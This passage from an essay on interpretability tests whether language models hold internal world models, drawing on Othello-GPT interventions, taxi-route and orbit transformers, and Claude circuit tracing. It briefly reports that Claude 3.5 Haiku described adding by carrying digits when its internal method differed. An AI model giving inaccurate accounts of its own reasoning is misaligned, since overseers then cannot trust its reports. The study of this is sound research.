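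The corrected scores are approximate. A better predictor would raise the floor and lower the scores, while a ceiling below 1 would raise the positive ones. The scores also depend on what counts as a simple description of the input. Garg's floor for places measures how much can be predicted from the letters of a name, while Barenholtz's vectors measure how much can be predicted from word associations. A probe can beat the first baseline but barely improve on the second, so researchers should choose the comparison before they see the scores.

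### What a good score rules out

If a simple probe scores far above the baseline on new items but fails on an untrained copy of the model, the activations carry information that came from the model's training or its own processing, not just from the wording or the probe. This result refutes the claim that a language model's internal states have no systematic relation to the things text describes.

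Finding places and dates in a model's internal states with a probe doesn't refute the memorization account, because a model that had merely stored many facts about Paris would also pass. We would expect a good score under both the memorization and internal-model accounts, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. Facts that a model can't have stored are more informative, such as the position in a new game of Othello, where one probe recovered 92% of the headroom.

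A poor score is also weak evidence, because the information may be in another layer or in a form that a linear probe can't read. Someone who tested only the early layers of Llama-3.1-8B would have concluded that it has no marker of truth that also works for negated statements.

Even an excellent probe score doesn't show that the model uses the information. Levinstein and Herrmann compare a probe to someone whose uncle gives stock tips that are always wrong. This person can forecast prices very well by reversing every tip. The forecasts depend entirely on what the uncle says, but he doesn't believe them or use them when he buys shares. A probe could likewise extract the right answer from activations that lead the model to give the wrong one.

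## Altering internal states to see what the model uses

One way to find out whether someone relies on an uncle's stock tips is to change a tip and see whether they buy different shares. Researchers can do something similar to a language model. In an intervention, they deliberately change the model's internal activations and observe how its output changes:

1. Use a probe to find how the activations encode some fact, such as whose disc is on a square of a game board.
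2. Work out what the model should do if that fact were different.
3. Run the model on the original input, but change the activations partway through so that they encode the different fact.
4. Compare the output with the prediction from step 2, and with the output when nobody changes anything.

The prediction in step 2 matters because damaging almost any part of a network will change its output somehow. Only a change that matches what the altered fact implies shows that the model uses the information.

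Dramatic changes can be hard to interpret without such a prediction. Beckmann and Queloz describe an experiment by Templeton and colleagues (2024), who found a feature in the model Claude 3 Sonnet that responded most strongly to mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge. When they held the feature at ten times its normal maximum, the model turned every conversation to the bridge. When asked about its physical form, it answered that it was the bridge. The feature clearly influences what the model writes, but no ordinary text would activate it so strongly. Nobody can say what a model that understands bridges ought to answer in that state, whereas the rules of a board game determine the right answer for every position.

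Researchers can also use interventions to explain a model's mistakes. When a probe reads "plural" for a singular subject and the model then writes a plural verb, they can change the activations to encode "singular". If the verb becomes singular, the incorrect encoding caused the mistake; otherwise, the mistake came from somewhere else.

Yetman reports that Harding (2023) adds a third condition for representation, besides information and use, which is that such misrepresentation must be possible. Yetman omits this condition, arguing that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains success or failure by itself. The test for misrepresentation is useful whoever is right, because it examines errors that arise in normal operation, whereas most interventions put a model in a state it wouldn't have reached on its own.

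### A network that learned Othello from lists of moves

The best-known interventions of this kind are on a small network that plays Othello, a game in which two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each new disc must trap a straight line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. The training data contained only lists of moves, such as "E3, D3, C5", with no description of the board or of which squares were next to each other. In new games, the model's top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. To check for memorization, the researchers trained another copy without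 any of the games that open with C5, one of the four possible first moves. On test games that were not in its training data, this copy's top prediction was illegal 0.02% of the time.

They then trained probes to read whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong more than 20% of the time, not much better than on an untrained network. More flexible probes, which were small neural networks, were wrong 1.7% of the time, compared with about 26% on an untrained network. The essay *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* objects that a probe this flexible might itself have worked out the board from a record of the moves.

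The interventions partly answer this. Suppose the current player has a disc on C4, the opponent has discs on D4 and E4, and F4 is empty. Playing F4 is legal because it traps D4 and E4. If E4 belonged to the current player instead, F4 would trap nothing in that row. Li and colleagues changed the activations until the probe's output for one square switched to a different colour, without changing the list of moves given to the network. They then took the network's N most probable moves, where N is the number of legal moves on the altered board, and counted the legal moves missing from that set plus the illegal moves in it.

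The table shows the average number of errors per board, along with the results of a later study that used a simpler kind of edit.

| Study | Edit | Errors without the edit | Errors with the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Change one disc, possible board | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Li and colleagues | Change one disc, impossible board | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Nanda and colleagues | Change one disc | 2.72 | 0.10 |
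| Nanda and colleagues | Remove one disc | 2.73 | 0.02 |

Each wrong move counts as two errors because it takes the place of a right one, so an average of 0.12 means about one wrong move in every 17 boards. The "impossible" boards can't arise in any legal game, so the network could not have retrieved its moves from a game that reached the same board.

The edits didn't always last. In one example from Li and colleagues, the next layer restored the disc's original colour, because later layers also use information that the edit didn't change. The researchers had to repeat the edit at each later layer to make the new board state last.

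### "Mine" and "yours"

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found out why the linear probes had failed. Othello-GPT labels discs as belonging to the player whose turn it is ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), rather than as black or white. This is simpler because the rule for a legal move is then the same for both players. Black discs are "mine" on Black's turns and "yours" on White's, so a single weighted sum can't identify them on every turn. When Nanda and colleagues used the new labels, the linear probes' accuracy rose from about 75% to 99.6%.

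The discovery also made the edits much simpler. To turn an opponent's disc into the current player's, they added one list of numbers to the activations at every layer:

x′ = x + αp

Here x is the original activations, p is the probe's direction for "mine" on that square, and α sets the size of the change.

Garg's correction for what the input shows directly makes the contrast between the two sets of labels clearer. A program that records who placed each disc, but not which discs change colour, gets 80% of the squares right. The linear probe for black and white scored 74%, which is below this floor and amounts to −30% of the gap between the floor and a perfect score. A flexible probe recovered 45% of that gap. With "mine" and "yours", where the floor is 81%, a linear probe recovered 92% of the gap. Someone who had tried only the first probe might have concluded that the network kept no record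 of which discs had changed colour.

*LLMs and World Models, Part 2* describes its author's failed attempt, with collaborators, to disprove this result. Other studies suggest that the result extends to other networks. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) reports that seven language models learned similar board features from Othello games, though they did less well at predicting two moves ahead. *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (2024) applies the test to a network that had learned chess from game transcripts. The researchers delete a piece that the network is about to move from its internal board, then check whether its next moves are legal without that piece. After this edit, the network sometimes moved another piece onto the deleted piece's square, which is legal on the altered board but illegal on the real one, where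 the square is still occupied.

The internal board also has more structure than a list of facts about squares. A set of linear probes for Othello uses 192 separate directions, one for each of three possible states of 64 squares. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, showed that one code for each square and one for each state are enough, if a fixed operation combines them. They write the board as

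B = Σₛ rₛ ⊗ f₍ₛ₎

where rₛ is the code for square s, f₍ₛ₎ is the code for whatever occupies it, and ⊗ multiplies every number in the first code by every number in the second. To change a disc, they swapped one of these products for another. The network's moves then matched the altered board almost perfectly, even when they changed several squares at once.

These codes are reusable parts of the kind that Fodor and Pylyshyn said a mind needs. They could still say that the network merely implements a symbol system. But nobody built the symbols in, so their argument can't rule out that training on sequences produces them.

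### Information that a network doesn't use

Smaller versions of Othello-GPT show why the intervention is necessary. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a one-layer network made legal moves about 95% of the time. A linear probe could read the board from it about as well as from the first layer of a larger network. But interventions showed that the one-layer network did not use this information to choose its moves, while a four-layer network did. A probe alone would have suggested that both networks had an internal model of the board.

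*Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) gives another example, using language models trained by reinforcement learning on a board game. At every layer, probes separated boards that can occur in play from boards that can't without a single error, partly by counting pieces. Yet the models proposed moves on the impossible boards without flagging a problem. This isn't a failure of understanding, since nobody had trained them to flag such boards, but it shows that a model's activations can contain a perfect answer to a question even when that answer doesn't affect what the model does.

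Even the full Othello-GPT doesn't always need a complete internal board to find legal moves. From about the middle of the game, Nanda and colleagues often found the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board. They suggest that a shortcut may be enough late in the game, because an empty square is more likely to be a legal move as the board fills up. The network might combine "empty" with a simple feature such as "surrounded by my discs" or "on the border". Yet edits to the internal board still worked in late positions, leaving only 0.11 errors on average, so the network seems to use both the shortcut and the board.

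### A bag of local rules

These experiments show that Othello-GPT represents the board and uses that representation, but not how it computes it. *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* recounts how a group of student researchers investigated this in 2024 and found many separate rules, each concerned with a small part of the board. One neuron, for example, roughly marks B4, C4 and D4 as "yours" if someone has just played A4 and B4 and C4 are occupied. Such rules are sometimes wrong and sometimes contradict one another, but together they nearly always produce the right board. The students concluded that the network probably has no single, compact procedure for updating the board.

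In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) automated the search for such rules. For each neuron, they trained a decision tree to predict the neuron's activity from the answers to up to four yes-or-no questions about the board. The trees worked well for 913 of the 2,048 neurons they examined in layer 5, a layer that helps turn the board into legal moves. When they replaced such neurons with their trees, the network's moves were still almost all legal.

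Singh and colleagues also checked that the neurons do what the trees describe. A move to H3, for example, may be legal because of a diagonal line or because of a row. They switched off the neurons for one pattern and measured how much less probable the move became. Away from the centre of the board, the move's probability fell by more than 90% in 34% of the positions where that pattern made it legal, but in only 8% of those where a different pattern did. The neurons' effects are therefore fairly specific to their pattern. But the move remained reasonably probable in most positions, so other parts of the network must contribute too.

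A rulebook made of local rules should have gaps, and Othello-GPT shows signs of some. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) found that the total probability the network gives to illegal moves is low for most of the game but rises to 7.1% by move 58. (The much smaller figure of 0.01% counts only cases in which the network's first choice is illegal.) They also fed the network games containing illegal moves. Probes could tell these from legal moves, and could distinguish playing on an occupied square, trapping nothing and moving out of turn. The network evidently carries information about broken rules, but the researchers left for later work the interventions needed to test whether it uses that information.

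The training data makes a large difference. Li and colleagues trained another copy of the network on about 112,000 games between strong human players, and its first choice was illegal 5% of the time. Cao and colleagues cite work by Vafa and others in which a network trained on championship games could accept a move after one opening but reject it after another that led to the same board. When the testers replaced even a small fraction of this network's moves with other legal ones, most of its games became invalid. A network that chose its moves only from an accurate internal board would not have made either kind of error.

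### What each side can claim from Othello

Othello-GPT plays legally in games it has never seen and adjusts to boards that can't occur in legal play, which memorization can't explain. When researchers changed one square in the internal board state of the network trained on random games, the moves that depended on that square changed to fit, with few exceptions, as the internal-model account predicts.

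Supporters of the heuristics account can point out that local rules compute the board and other local rules turn it into moves. They can also explain the results on impossible boards, since changing a single disc leaves most of the small patterns on the board familiar, and rules about those patterns will usually still work. One could test this explanation by editing many squares at once, so that the local patterns are also rare in training, and checking whether errors increase more there than on equally crowded boards with common patterns.

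Much of the argument about whether Othello-GPT has "a world model or a bag of heuristics" is therefore about words. The two descriptions fit different stages of the same calculation, in which many small rules produce a single representation of the board and many small rules then use it. How far the rules extend beyond the training games is still a factual question. We can also learn little about chatbots directly from Othello-GPT. It was trained on only one simple game, with 20 million examples, whereas a chatbot's training text covers most subjects less thoroughly.

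### Methods inside other networks

The clearest case of a network replacing memorized answers with a general method involves clock arithmetic, in which numbers start again after reaching a maximum, so 9 + 5 = 2 on a 12-hour clock. A small transformer trained on part of the addition table can show "grokking", in which it first memorizes the training examples and later suddenly starts answering new ones correctly.

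In 2023 Neel Nanda and other researchers worked out what one of these networks had learned. It treats each number as an angle on a circle, so that adding numbers means adding angles. On the 12-hour clock, 9 is 270° and 5 is 150°. Their sum is 420°, a full turn plus 60°, which is 2 o'clock. The network combines angles with formulas from school trigonometry, such as

cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b

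The network does this on several circles at once, with the numbers advancing at a different speed on each. It failed when the researchers removed the few components that encode these circles, but still worked when they removed the others. They also found that the method had been developing gradually while the network still got new sums wrong. The sudden improvement came when training removed the memorized answers that had been interfering. Beckmann and Queloz add that such networks usually become simpler at this point, measured by how briefly they can be described.

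Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025) found a comparable change in a transformer trained to track variables through short programs. If a program contains "a = 4", "b = a" and "c = b", the network must output 4 for c and ignore other chains of assignments. At first it picked numbers from the program at random. Then it relied on a shortcut that favoured assignments near the beginning, and finally it learned to follow the chain. Interventions showed that it copied values between internal locations, much as a computer copies them between memory addresses. Like the clock arithmetic network, this one is small and has only one task, so the result shows that training can produce a general method, but not that large models generally have one.

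Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024) searched GPT-2, an early language model, for the mechanism behind simple syllogisms ("All A are B, all B are C, therefore all A are C"). They found one that didn't depend on which letters stood for the terms. But when the terms were ordinary words, other parts of the network added what it had learned about those things, which could interfere with the logic. If larger models work similarly, they may prefer believable conclusions even though they have a general rule, because their beliefs compete with it.

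In the best-known work on a commercial model, Anthropic researchers in 2025 traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku named the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found an intermediate step representing Texas between "Dallas" and "Austin". When they replaced the internal features for Texas with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento", which it would not have done if it had merely stored "Austin" as the answer to this question. They also found a weaker direct link from Dallas to Austin, so the model combined a two-step inference with an association.

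In a second case, the model had to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" were active before the model wrote the first word of the second line. When the researchers suppressed them, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they inserted "green" instead, it wrote a sensible line that ended in "green", without a rhyme. The model therefore planned the end of the line and wrote words that led to it, though it produced them one at a time. GPT-4o's failure to rhyme with "out" could be a failure of this sort of planning, and the same kind of intervention on that model could test this.

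The third case was 36 + 59. One path through the model estimated the size of the answer, while another computed that numbers ending in 6 and 9 have a sum ending in 5. Together they gave 95. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described adding the units and carrying the one, which is a correct way to add but not what it had done. It had probably learned this explanation from texts about arithmetic, and had learned its own method separately, by predicting answers.

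These cases support both sides. The California result is good evidence that the model uses an internal step, while the addition looks like a pair of heuristics, although the path for the last digit is exact. Anthropic's researchers said their method gave a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so the published examples are evidence of what can happen inside such a model, not of what usually happens.

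### Rivals or two ends of a scale

The explanations "many local rules" and "one compact model" differ only in degree. A short program could check every square of an Othello board in all eight directions. If a machine ran all these checks at the same time, anyone looking inside it would see hundreds of separate local rules.

Othello-GPT's architecture partly explains why it works like this. A person updates the board after each move, which can take 60 steps in a row. As Nanda and colleagues point out, a transformer can't feed each finished board back in to compute the next, so it would need as many layers as there are moves to work this way. Othello-GPT has only eight layers, so its failure to update the board move by move is weak evidence that it has no general procedure.

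To place a network on the scale, researchers could write out the rules it uses and look for a shorter description that generates them:

compactness = 1 − (length of the shortest description found ÷ length of the rules written out one by one)

A list of unrelated rules would score close to 0. If the rule for A4 were the same as the rule for every other square, only shifted, one sentence could replace dozens of rules and the score would approach 1. Singh and colleagues' decision trees would be a good place to start, although they describe fewer than half of the layer-5 neurons well. The score would depend on the language used for the description, and failing to find a short description doesn't prove that none exists. The score would be most useful for comparing networks, or the same network at different stages of training.

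Interventions can measure whether the network itself shares a rule between cases, which a description can't. If one component handles trapped discs everywhere, damaging it should cause errors all over the board, whereas the damage should stay local if each region has its own copy. A network of identical copies would still have a high compactness score, so the two measurements can give different results. They could also differ for Claude's addition, where the path for last digits might serve every sum while the path for size might consist of many rough estimates for particular ranges.

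*LLMs and World Models, Part 2* suggests that people form compact models partly because human memory couldn't hold thousands of special rules for Othello, whereas a network with 25 million parameters has room for them. The essay gives the example of a test on a 10 × 10 board. Someone who knows the rules of Othello can play on it immediately. Othello-GPT has no tokens for the extra squares, so it would need further training first, and the amount it needed would show how much of its knowledge was about Othello rather than 64 particular squares.

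## Testing what a model carries over to new tasks

In the early seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler discovered that planets move around the sun in ellipses, which let astronomers predict a planet's position very accurately. But they couldn't use the ellipses alone to work out how hard the sun pulls on a planet, or how a cannonball will fall. Both can be calculated from Isaac Newton's laws, and Kepler's ellipses follow from those laws too. Someone who sees only a list of accurate predictions can't tell which method produced it, but can find out by asking for something new, such as the force.

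A network trained to predict sequences raises the same problem, because good predictions may require very little knowledge. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives an extreme example using a version of Connect Four. Players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full, and a move is illegal only if its column has no room left. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

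### Directions without a map

The main experiment in the same study used taxi rides in Manhattan. The researchers wrote each ride as an origin, a destination and a list of directions such as "north, northwest, east", and trained transformers to predict the next direction. The training data included no map of the 4,580 intersections. They trained one transformer on the shortest routes between places, another on routes that were shortest after random changes to the street lengths, and another on rides that wandered at random.

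The network trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route between new pairs of places 97% of the time. Probes also correctly identified the taxi's current intersection from each network's activations more than 90% of the time.

To find out whether the networks had a coherent map, Vafa and colleagues compared what they would accept after different routes. A network "accepts" a continuation if it gives every move in it a probability above 1%. The researchers used two measures:

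- Compression uses two routes that end at the same intersection and have the same destination. The same moves are possible from there, so the network should accept the same continuations after both. By definition, a pair scores 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't.
- Distinction uses two routes that lead to different situations. Some continuations are then legal after one route but not after the other. Recall is the share of these real differences that the network also makes. Precision is the share of the differences it makes that are real.

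Checking one move at a time can miss differences between two places, because those differences may take many moves to appear. The researchers also added detours by replacing some of the network's choices with random legal turns. The last four columns of the table show the percentage of routes that stayed valid when each move had the given chance of a detour.

| Training routes | Compression | Distinction: precision | Distinction: recall | No detours | 1% | 10% | 75% |
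|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 99 | 69 | 8 | 0 |
| Shortest, with altered lengths | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 96 | 52 | 3 | 0 |
| Random | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 99 | 99 | 100 | 74 |

The networks trained on shortest routes became useless after a few detours, as the heuristics account predicts. The network trained on random rides did much better. In MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding*, Vafa compares this with Othello, where random players make the bad moves that champions avoid, so their games show more of what the rules allow.

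The researchers also drew the map that the directions implied. They collected routes from the random-ride network for 6,400 pairs of places and added streets wherever a route required one. The resulting map was impossible, with streets labelled "northwest" that ran east and flyovers that crossed other streets. When the researchers put random errors into correct directions at the same rate, the map looked much more like Manhattan, so the network's errors weren't just random. Yet this network handled detours best, better even than the one that found 97% of the shortest routes.

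### A good map and a lost driver

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) later looked inside the random-ride network and came to a different conclusion in *World Modeling in Transformers*. They found that the network contains an accurate map and uses it to choose moves. For 99.6% of intersections, they could read the taxi's position from the activations with at least 90% accuracy on new rides. They then altered the activations to move the taxi's encoded position to one step from its destination. For 94% of the intersections they could test, the network chose the move that leads from the new position to the destination in more than half of the trials.

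The network made mistakes because it lost track of its position. Its codes for thousands of intersections overlap, so when the signal for one is weak, the signal for another can dominate. Training rides started nine moves from their destination, while the pairs behind the impossible map were typically 32 moves apart. On long rides that were still far from their destination, the signal for the true position weakened, and the network sometimes made a move that was legal at a different intersection but not at the true one. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the correct signal, the share of rides without an illegal move rose from 91.5% to 97.3%.

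This also changes what a low compression score means. Of the 146 pairs of routes the researchers examined, 94 failed the compression test, even though the network had encoded the right intersection after both routes in every pair. It failed because the continuations took it into long, unfamiliar rides, where it lost its way. Strengthening the position signal raised the compression score from 0.52 to 0.69, but success on a hard detour test rose only from 63% to 72%, so this repair didn't remove all the problems.

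By the same standard, Beckmann and colleagues could read only 13% and 17% of intersections from the networks trained on shortest routes. These networks remain good examples of accurate prediction without a good map, and supporters of the heuristics account can cite them. The random-ride network supports the internal-model account, but it also shows that a system can have an accurate model and still use it unreliably.

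### The inductive bias probe

The taxi tests examine a network after its training has ended. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, test how a network learns something new. Their method measures its inductive bias, the kind of rule a learning system tends to adopt when few examples leave several rules possible. Someone who understands orbits and sees a few forces should guess a rule that involves mass and distance. Despite its name, the inductive bias probe doesn't read activations:

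1. Choose a world model, which assigns each input to a state. In Othello, the input is a list of moves and the state is the resulting board.
2. Invent a small dataset that fits the world model, by giving each state a random label of 0 or 1 and labelling about 100 inputs accordingly.
3. Retrain a copy of the network on this dataset and record its predictions for other inputs.
4. Repeat with new labels, 100 times in all.

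The labels are arbitrary, so the researchers don't count right answers. They check which inputs receive the same prediction:

R-IB = P(m(x) = m(x′) | x and x′ lead to the same state)

D-IB = 1 − P(m(x) = m(x′) | x and x′ lead to different states)

Here m(x) is the retrained network's prediction for input x, and the probabilities are averages over pairs of inputs and over datasets. R-IB measures whether the network treats inputs alike when they lead to the same state. D-IB measures whether it distinguishes inputs that lead to different states.

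In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, Vafa compares one test to a frog that calls out "left", "right" or "stay" as it moves along a row of lily pads. Suppose there are two pads and the frog starts on the left one. "Stay" and "right, left" both leave it on the left pad, while "right" and "right, stay" leave it on the right pad, so the four inputs lead to two states. Suppose also that a learner ignores the pads and looks only at whether the last call was "right". It sees the labels for "stay" and "right" and has to predict the labels for the other two inputs.

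| Labels (left pad, right pad) | "stay" | "right, left" | "right" | "right, stay" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Two pairs of inputs lead to the same pad. The left-pad pair gets matching predictions in all four datasets and the right-pad pair in two, so R-IB = 6 ÷ 8 = 0.75. Four pairs lead to different pads, which makes 16 comparisons across the four datasets. The predictions match in 12 of them, so D-IB = 1 − 12 ÷ 16 = 0.25.

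A learner that tracked the frog would get an R-IB of 1 and a D-IB of 0.5, the highest possible here because the two pads receive the same random label half the time. A learner that always answered 0 would also get an R-IB of 1, but its D-IB would be 0, which is why the test needs both scores. Vafa and colleagues rescale their results so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. In this example, 2 × R-IB − 1 and 2 × D-IB would do that, and the last-call learner would get 0.5 on both.

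### Lily pads and Othello boards

The researchers trained several kinds of network to predict the frog's next call or the next move in Othello. With five pads, the networks' top prediction was always legal, and in Othello it was legal more than 99% of the time. The table gives rescaled scores on the probe. The "untrained" transformer started with random weights and learned only from the invented datasets.

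| Network | Five pads: respects | Five pads: distinguishes | Othello: respects | Othello: distinguishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, untrained | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Transformer | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| LSTM (an older recurrent network) | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Mamba-2 (a newer recurrent design) | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

The scores were good with two or three pads but fell as the researchers added more. Learning to predict moves in Othello made the transformer no better at treating games with the same board alike, and worse at telling different boards apart. This is surprising, since interventions on Othello-GPT showed that it uses an internal board to choose moves.

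Vafa and colleagues' explanation is that two different boards can allow the same legal moves, and a network that only has to predict moves doesn't need to tell them apart. The transformer's score for distinguishing boards was 0.46 when the boards allowed the same moves and 0.63 when they didn't, and every other network also scored lower when the moves were the same. When the researchers retrained a network to output the whole board, it often got some discs wrong but still produced a board with the right legal moves.

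The low scores for distinguishing boards are weaker evidence than they look. The invented labels are unrelated to what is on a board, but a learner could reasonably predict the same label for two boards that differ by one disc. The scores for respecting boards don't have this problem. If two orders of moves produce the same board, any rule about the board must give them the same label, and the transformer often gave them different labels.

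Much more carried over to less arbitrary tasks. When the researchers retrained the transformer to judge which colour had more discs, it was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for an untrained one. When they retrained it to judge whether black had more discs in the top or bottom half of the board, it was right 96.5% of the time, compared with 85.5% for an untrained one. The heuristics account can explain these results if the tasks share useful features, such as who owns a particular disc. But these results count against the idea that the transformer had learned only which moves are legal.

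### Orbits and nonsensical forces

The best-known use of the probe involves the earlier example of Kepler and Newton. Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the planets' next positions. Its predictions on new systems were almost perfect (R² above 0.9999).

Since the new tasks in this experiment required numbers rather than labels, the researchers measured how similar the retrained networks' predictions for two inputs were:

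similarity(x, x′) = −(average of (m(x) − m(x′))² over the invented datasets)

They compared this with the similarity for a program that received the true masses, positions and velocities. The two often differed, because the transformer made similar predictions for systems in very different states and different predictions for systems in similar states.

The researchers then retrained it to predict forces. In one test it learned from the true force at 1% of the points on the planets' orbits in our own solar system, and its predictions for the rest were poor. In another, it predicted the size of the force in many solar systems, and a search program looked for a formula that fitted its answers. Newton's law says that the force is proportional to m₁m₂ ÷ r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. For five samples of solar systems, the search found five different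 formulas, including:

- F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁))
- F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1 ÷ m₁)
- F ∝ cos(cos(exp(m₂)))

When a simple program received the true state and predicted each force from the two most similar examples, the search found Newton's law all five times. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it uses a different law for each sample.

But the odd formulas don't show that the transformer contains five laws, because a search program always returns some formula, even for predictions that are merely inaccurate. The comparison was also uneven, since a small planet's mass hardly affects its path and the transformer received only positions. The researchers reduced this problem by giving it two true forces for each system. They also tried pairs of bodies with similar masses, and the search still returned a wrong law. The test on our own solar system is better evidence, because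 the transformer failed even though the researchers had rescaled the forces for each planet so that it didn't need the masses.

### Did the coordinates cause the failure?

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) argue that the network's design explains much of this failure. The original study cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate token. At the start of training, each token's code is a random list of numbers, so the codes for bins 3,500 and 3,501 don't show that the bins are adjacent. The network has to learn the whole number line from examples.

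The original network hadn't learned positions well. When Liu and colleagues tried to read positions from its codes, they got an R² of only 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clouds. A network can't work out an inverse-square law if it doesn't represent how far apart two objects are.

In a simpler test with one coordinate, Liu and colleagues found that the error in the learned number line followed a formula:

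1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 ÷ D^1.15

V is the number of bins and D is the number of training tokens. If we double the number of bins, we need about 2.2 times as much data to keep the number line equally good. The improvement slowed with very large amounts of data.

The obvious solution is to give the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers. Vafa and colleagues had tried this and found that bins worked better. Liu and colleagues traced the problem to the network using its own slightly wrong predictions as input when it predicted many steps ahead. The errors grew until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew away. They fixed this by adding random noise to the positions during training, which taught the network to recover from small errors. With the right amount of noise, it predicted orbits better than the best network with bins for every amount of data they tried.

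Even then, with 100 past positions as input, the network did not learn Newton's forces. A linear probe read the dimensions and orientation of the ellipse most accurately from its activations, with an R² of about 0.998, compared with about 0.9 for forces. When Liu and colleagues gave the network only the last two positions, the result reversed, with an R² of 0.999 for forces and about 0.9 for the ellipse.

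Two positions are enough because of how Newton's laws work. For a short time step Δt,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last bends it towards the sun. A network given only two positions can therefore predict the next one by calculating the acceleration, while one given a hundred can fit an ellipse and continue the curve. Fitting an ellipse gave better long-range predictions because it averages out errors in individual positions.

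The same equation is a reason for caution about the score of 0.999. It makes each component of the force a weighted sum of three successive positions, so a linear probe can easily find the force in a network that holds the last two positions and predicts the next one accurately. Liu and colleagues didn't alter the activations or retrain the network on forces, so they haven't shown that it would carry its knowledge over to a new task. They also used a single planet and never varied the mass of the star, so their network can't have learned how gravity depends on mass.

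In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) retrained their networks on forces and kept the bins. They gave each network 25 true forces per orbit and measured how well its predicted directions matched the real ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 means no agreement on average. An ordinary network scored 0.34. A network that used positions relative to the star and also learned how its internal state should change as each body moves scored 0.54. When they doubled the star's mass without further retraining, the scores fell to 0.27 and 0.41. Although these results come from one training run per network, they suggest that better design helps but doesn't by itself produce Newton's law.

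Liu and colleagues' reply therefore rules out one reading of the original result, that transformers trained on orbits must end up with a jumble of heuristics. The network that failed represented distance poorly, and a similar network without this flaw learned a compact description of an orbit. But the claim that good prediction doesn't guarantee learning Newton's laws now has better support, because the network that predicted best had learned Kepler's ellipses. To get a network that learned forces, the researchers had to impose a restriction that suits Newton's laws, and this made the predictions worse.

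Whether the ellipse-fitting network "understands orbits" is partly a question about words. The network has an internal model of an orbit's shape and reliably predicts positions. People who agree on both points can still disagree about whether it would learn to predict forces from a few examples, which they could test by retraining it.

### From small networks to large language models

Each of these networks learned a single subject from scratch. A large language model has read physics textbooks, so it may already know Newton's law, and it may have learned general ways of working out a rule from data. Its successes and failures on such tests could have quite different causes from those of these networks.

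Vafa and colleagues ran a small test on three reasoning models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of five solar systems, they gave a model 450 positions of a planet and the size of the force at ten of them, and asked for the force at the rest. They said the planet was orbiting a sun but called the forces "outcomes". Most predictions were poor, and the search for a formula didn't find Newton's law.

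A solver who thought of gravity could have done well. In the published example, the planet is at (−26.06, −7.01) when the outcome is 0.00002908. Its squared distance from the sun is about 728, and multiplying that by the outcome gives 0.0212. If the force follows an inverse-square law, this product should be the same at every point, which the solver can check against the other nine values. At the last position, (−20.28, −15.66), the squared distance is about 657, so the missing outcome should be 0.0212 ÷ 657, or about 0.0000323.

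The models surely knew the law, so they either failed to recognise that it applied or failed to carry out the calculation for hundreds of points. The researchers could have separated these explanations by asking what the outcomes were, or by letting the models write a program. The test is evidence that these models didn't reliably use their knowledge without a hint, not that they lacked it.

In *Can LLMs accelerate science?*, Panchekha describes a harder version of the problem. He gave a version of ChatGPT Pro simulated observations of the sun and a planet like Mars, but said they came from a "nanocircuit". At one point the model tried combining two circles, which amounts to a planet orbiting the sun in a circle. It never reached ellipses, and after 67 minutes it reported a "breathing-orbit system". This was one attempt with an older model, and the false description may have misled it.

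In the taxi study, Vafa and colleagues also gave eight language models puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single solution, but it did badly on compression, which here requires a model to treat clues alike if they leave the same arrangements possible. For example, "A is in seat 2" and "B is two seats away from C" both put A in the middle, so a model should allow the same further statements after either. GPT-4's compression score was 0.21, and the others ranged from 0.08 to 0.53. These models date from 2024 or earlier, and the score is strict, since a single inconsistency makes a pair of clues fail. As with the taxi network, a low score also doesn't show whether a model misrepresented the situation or went wrong later.

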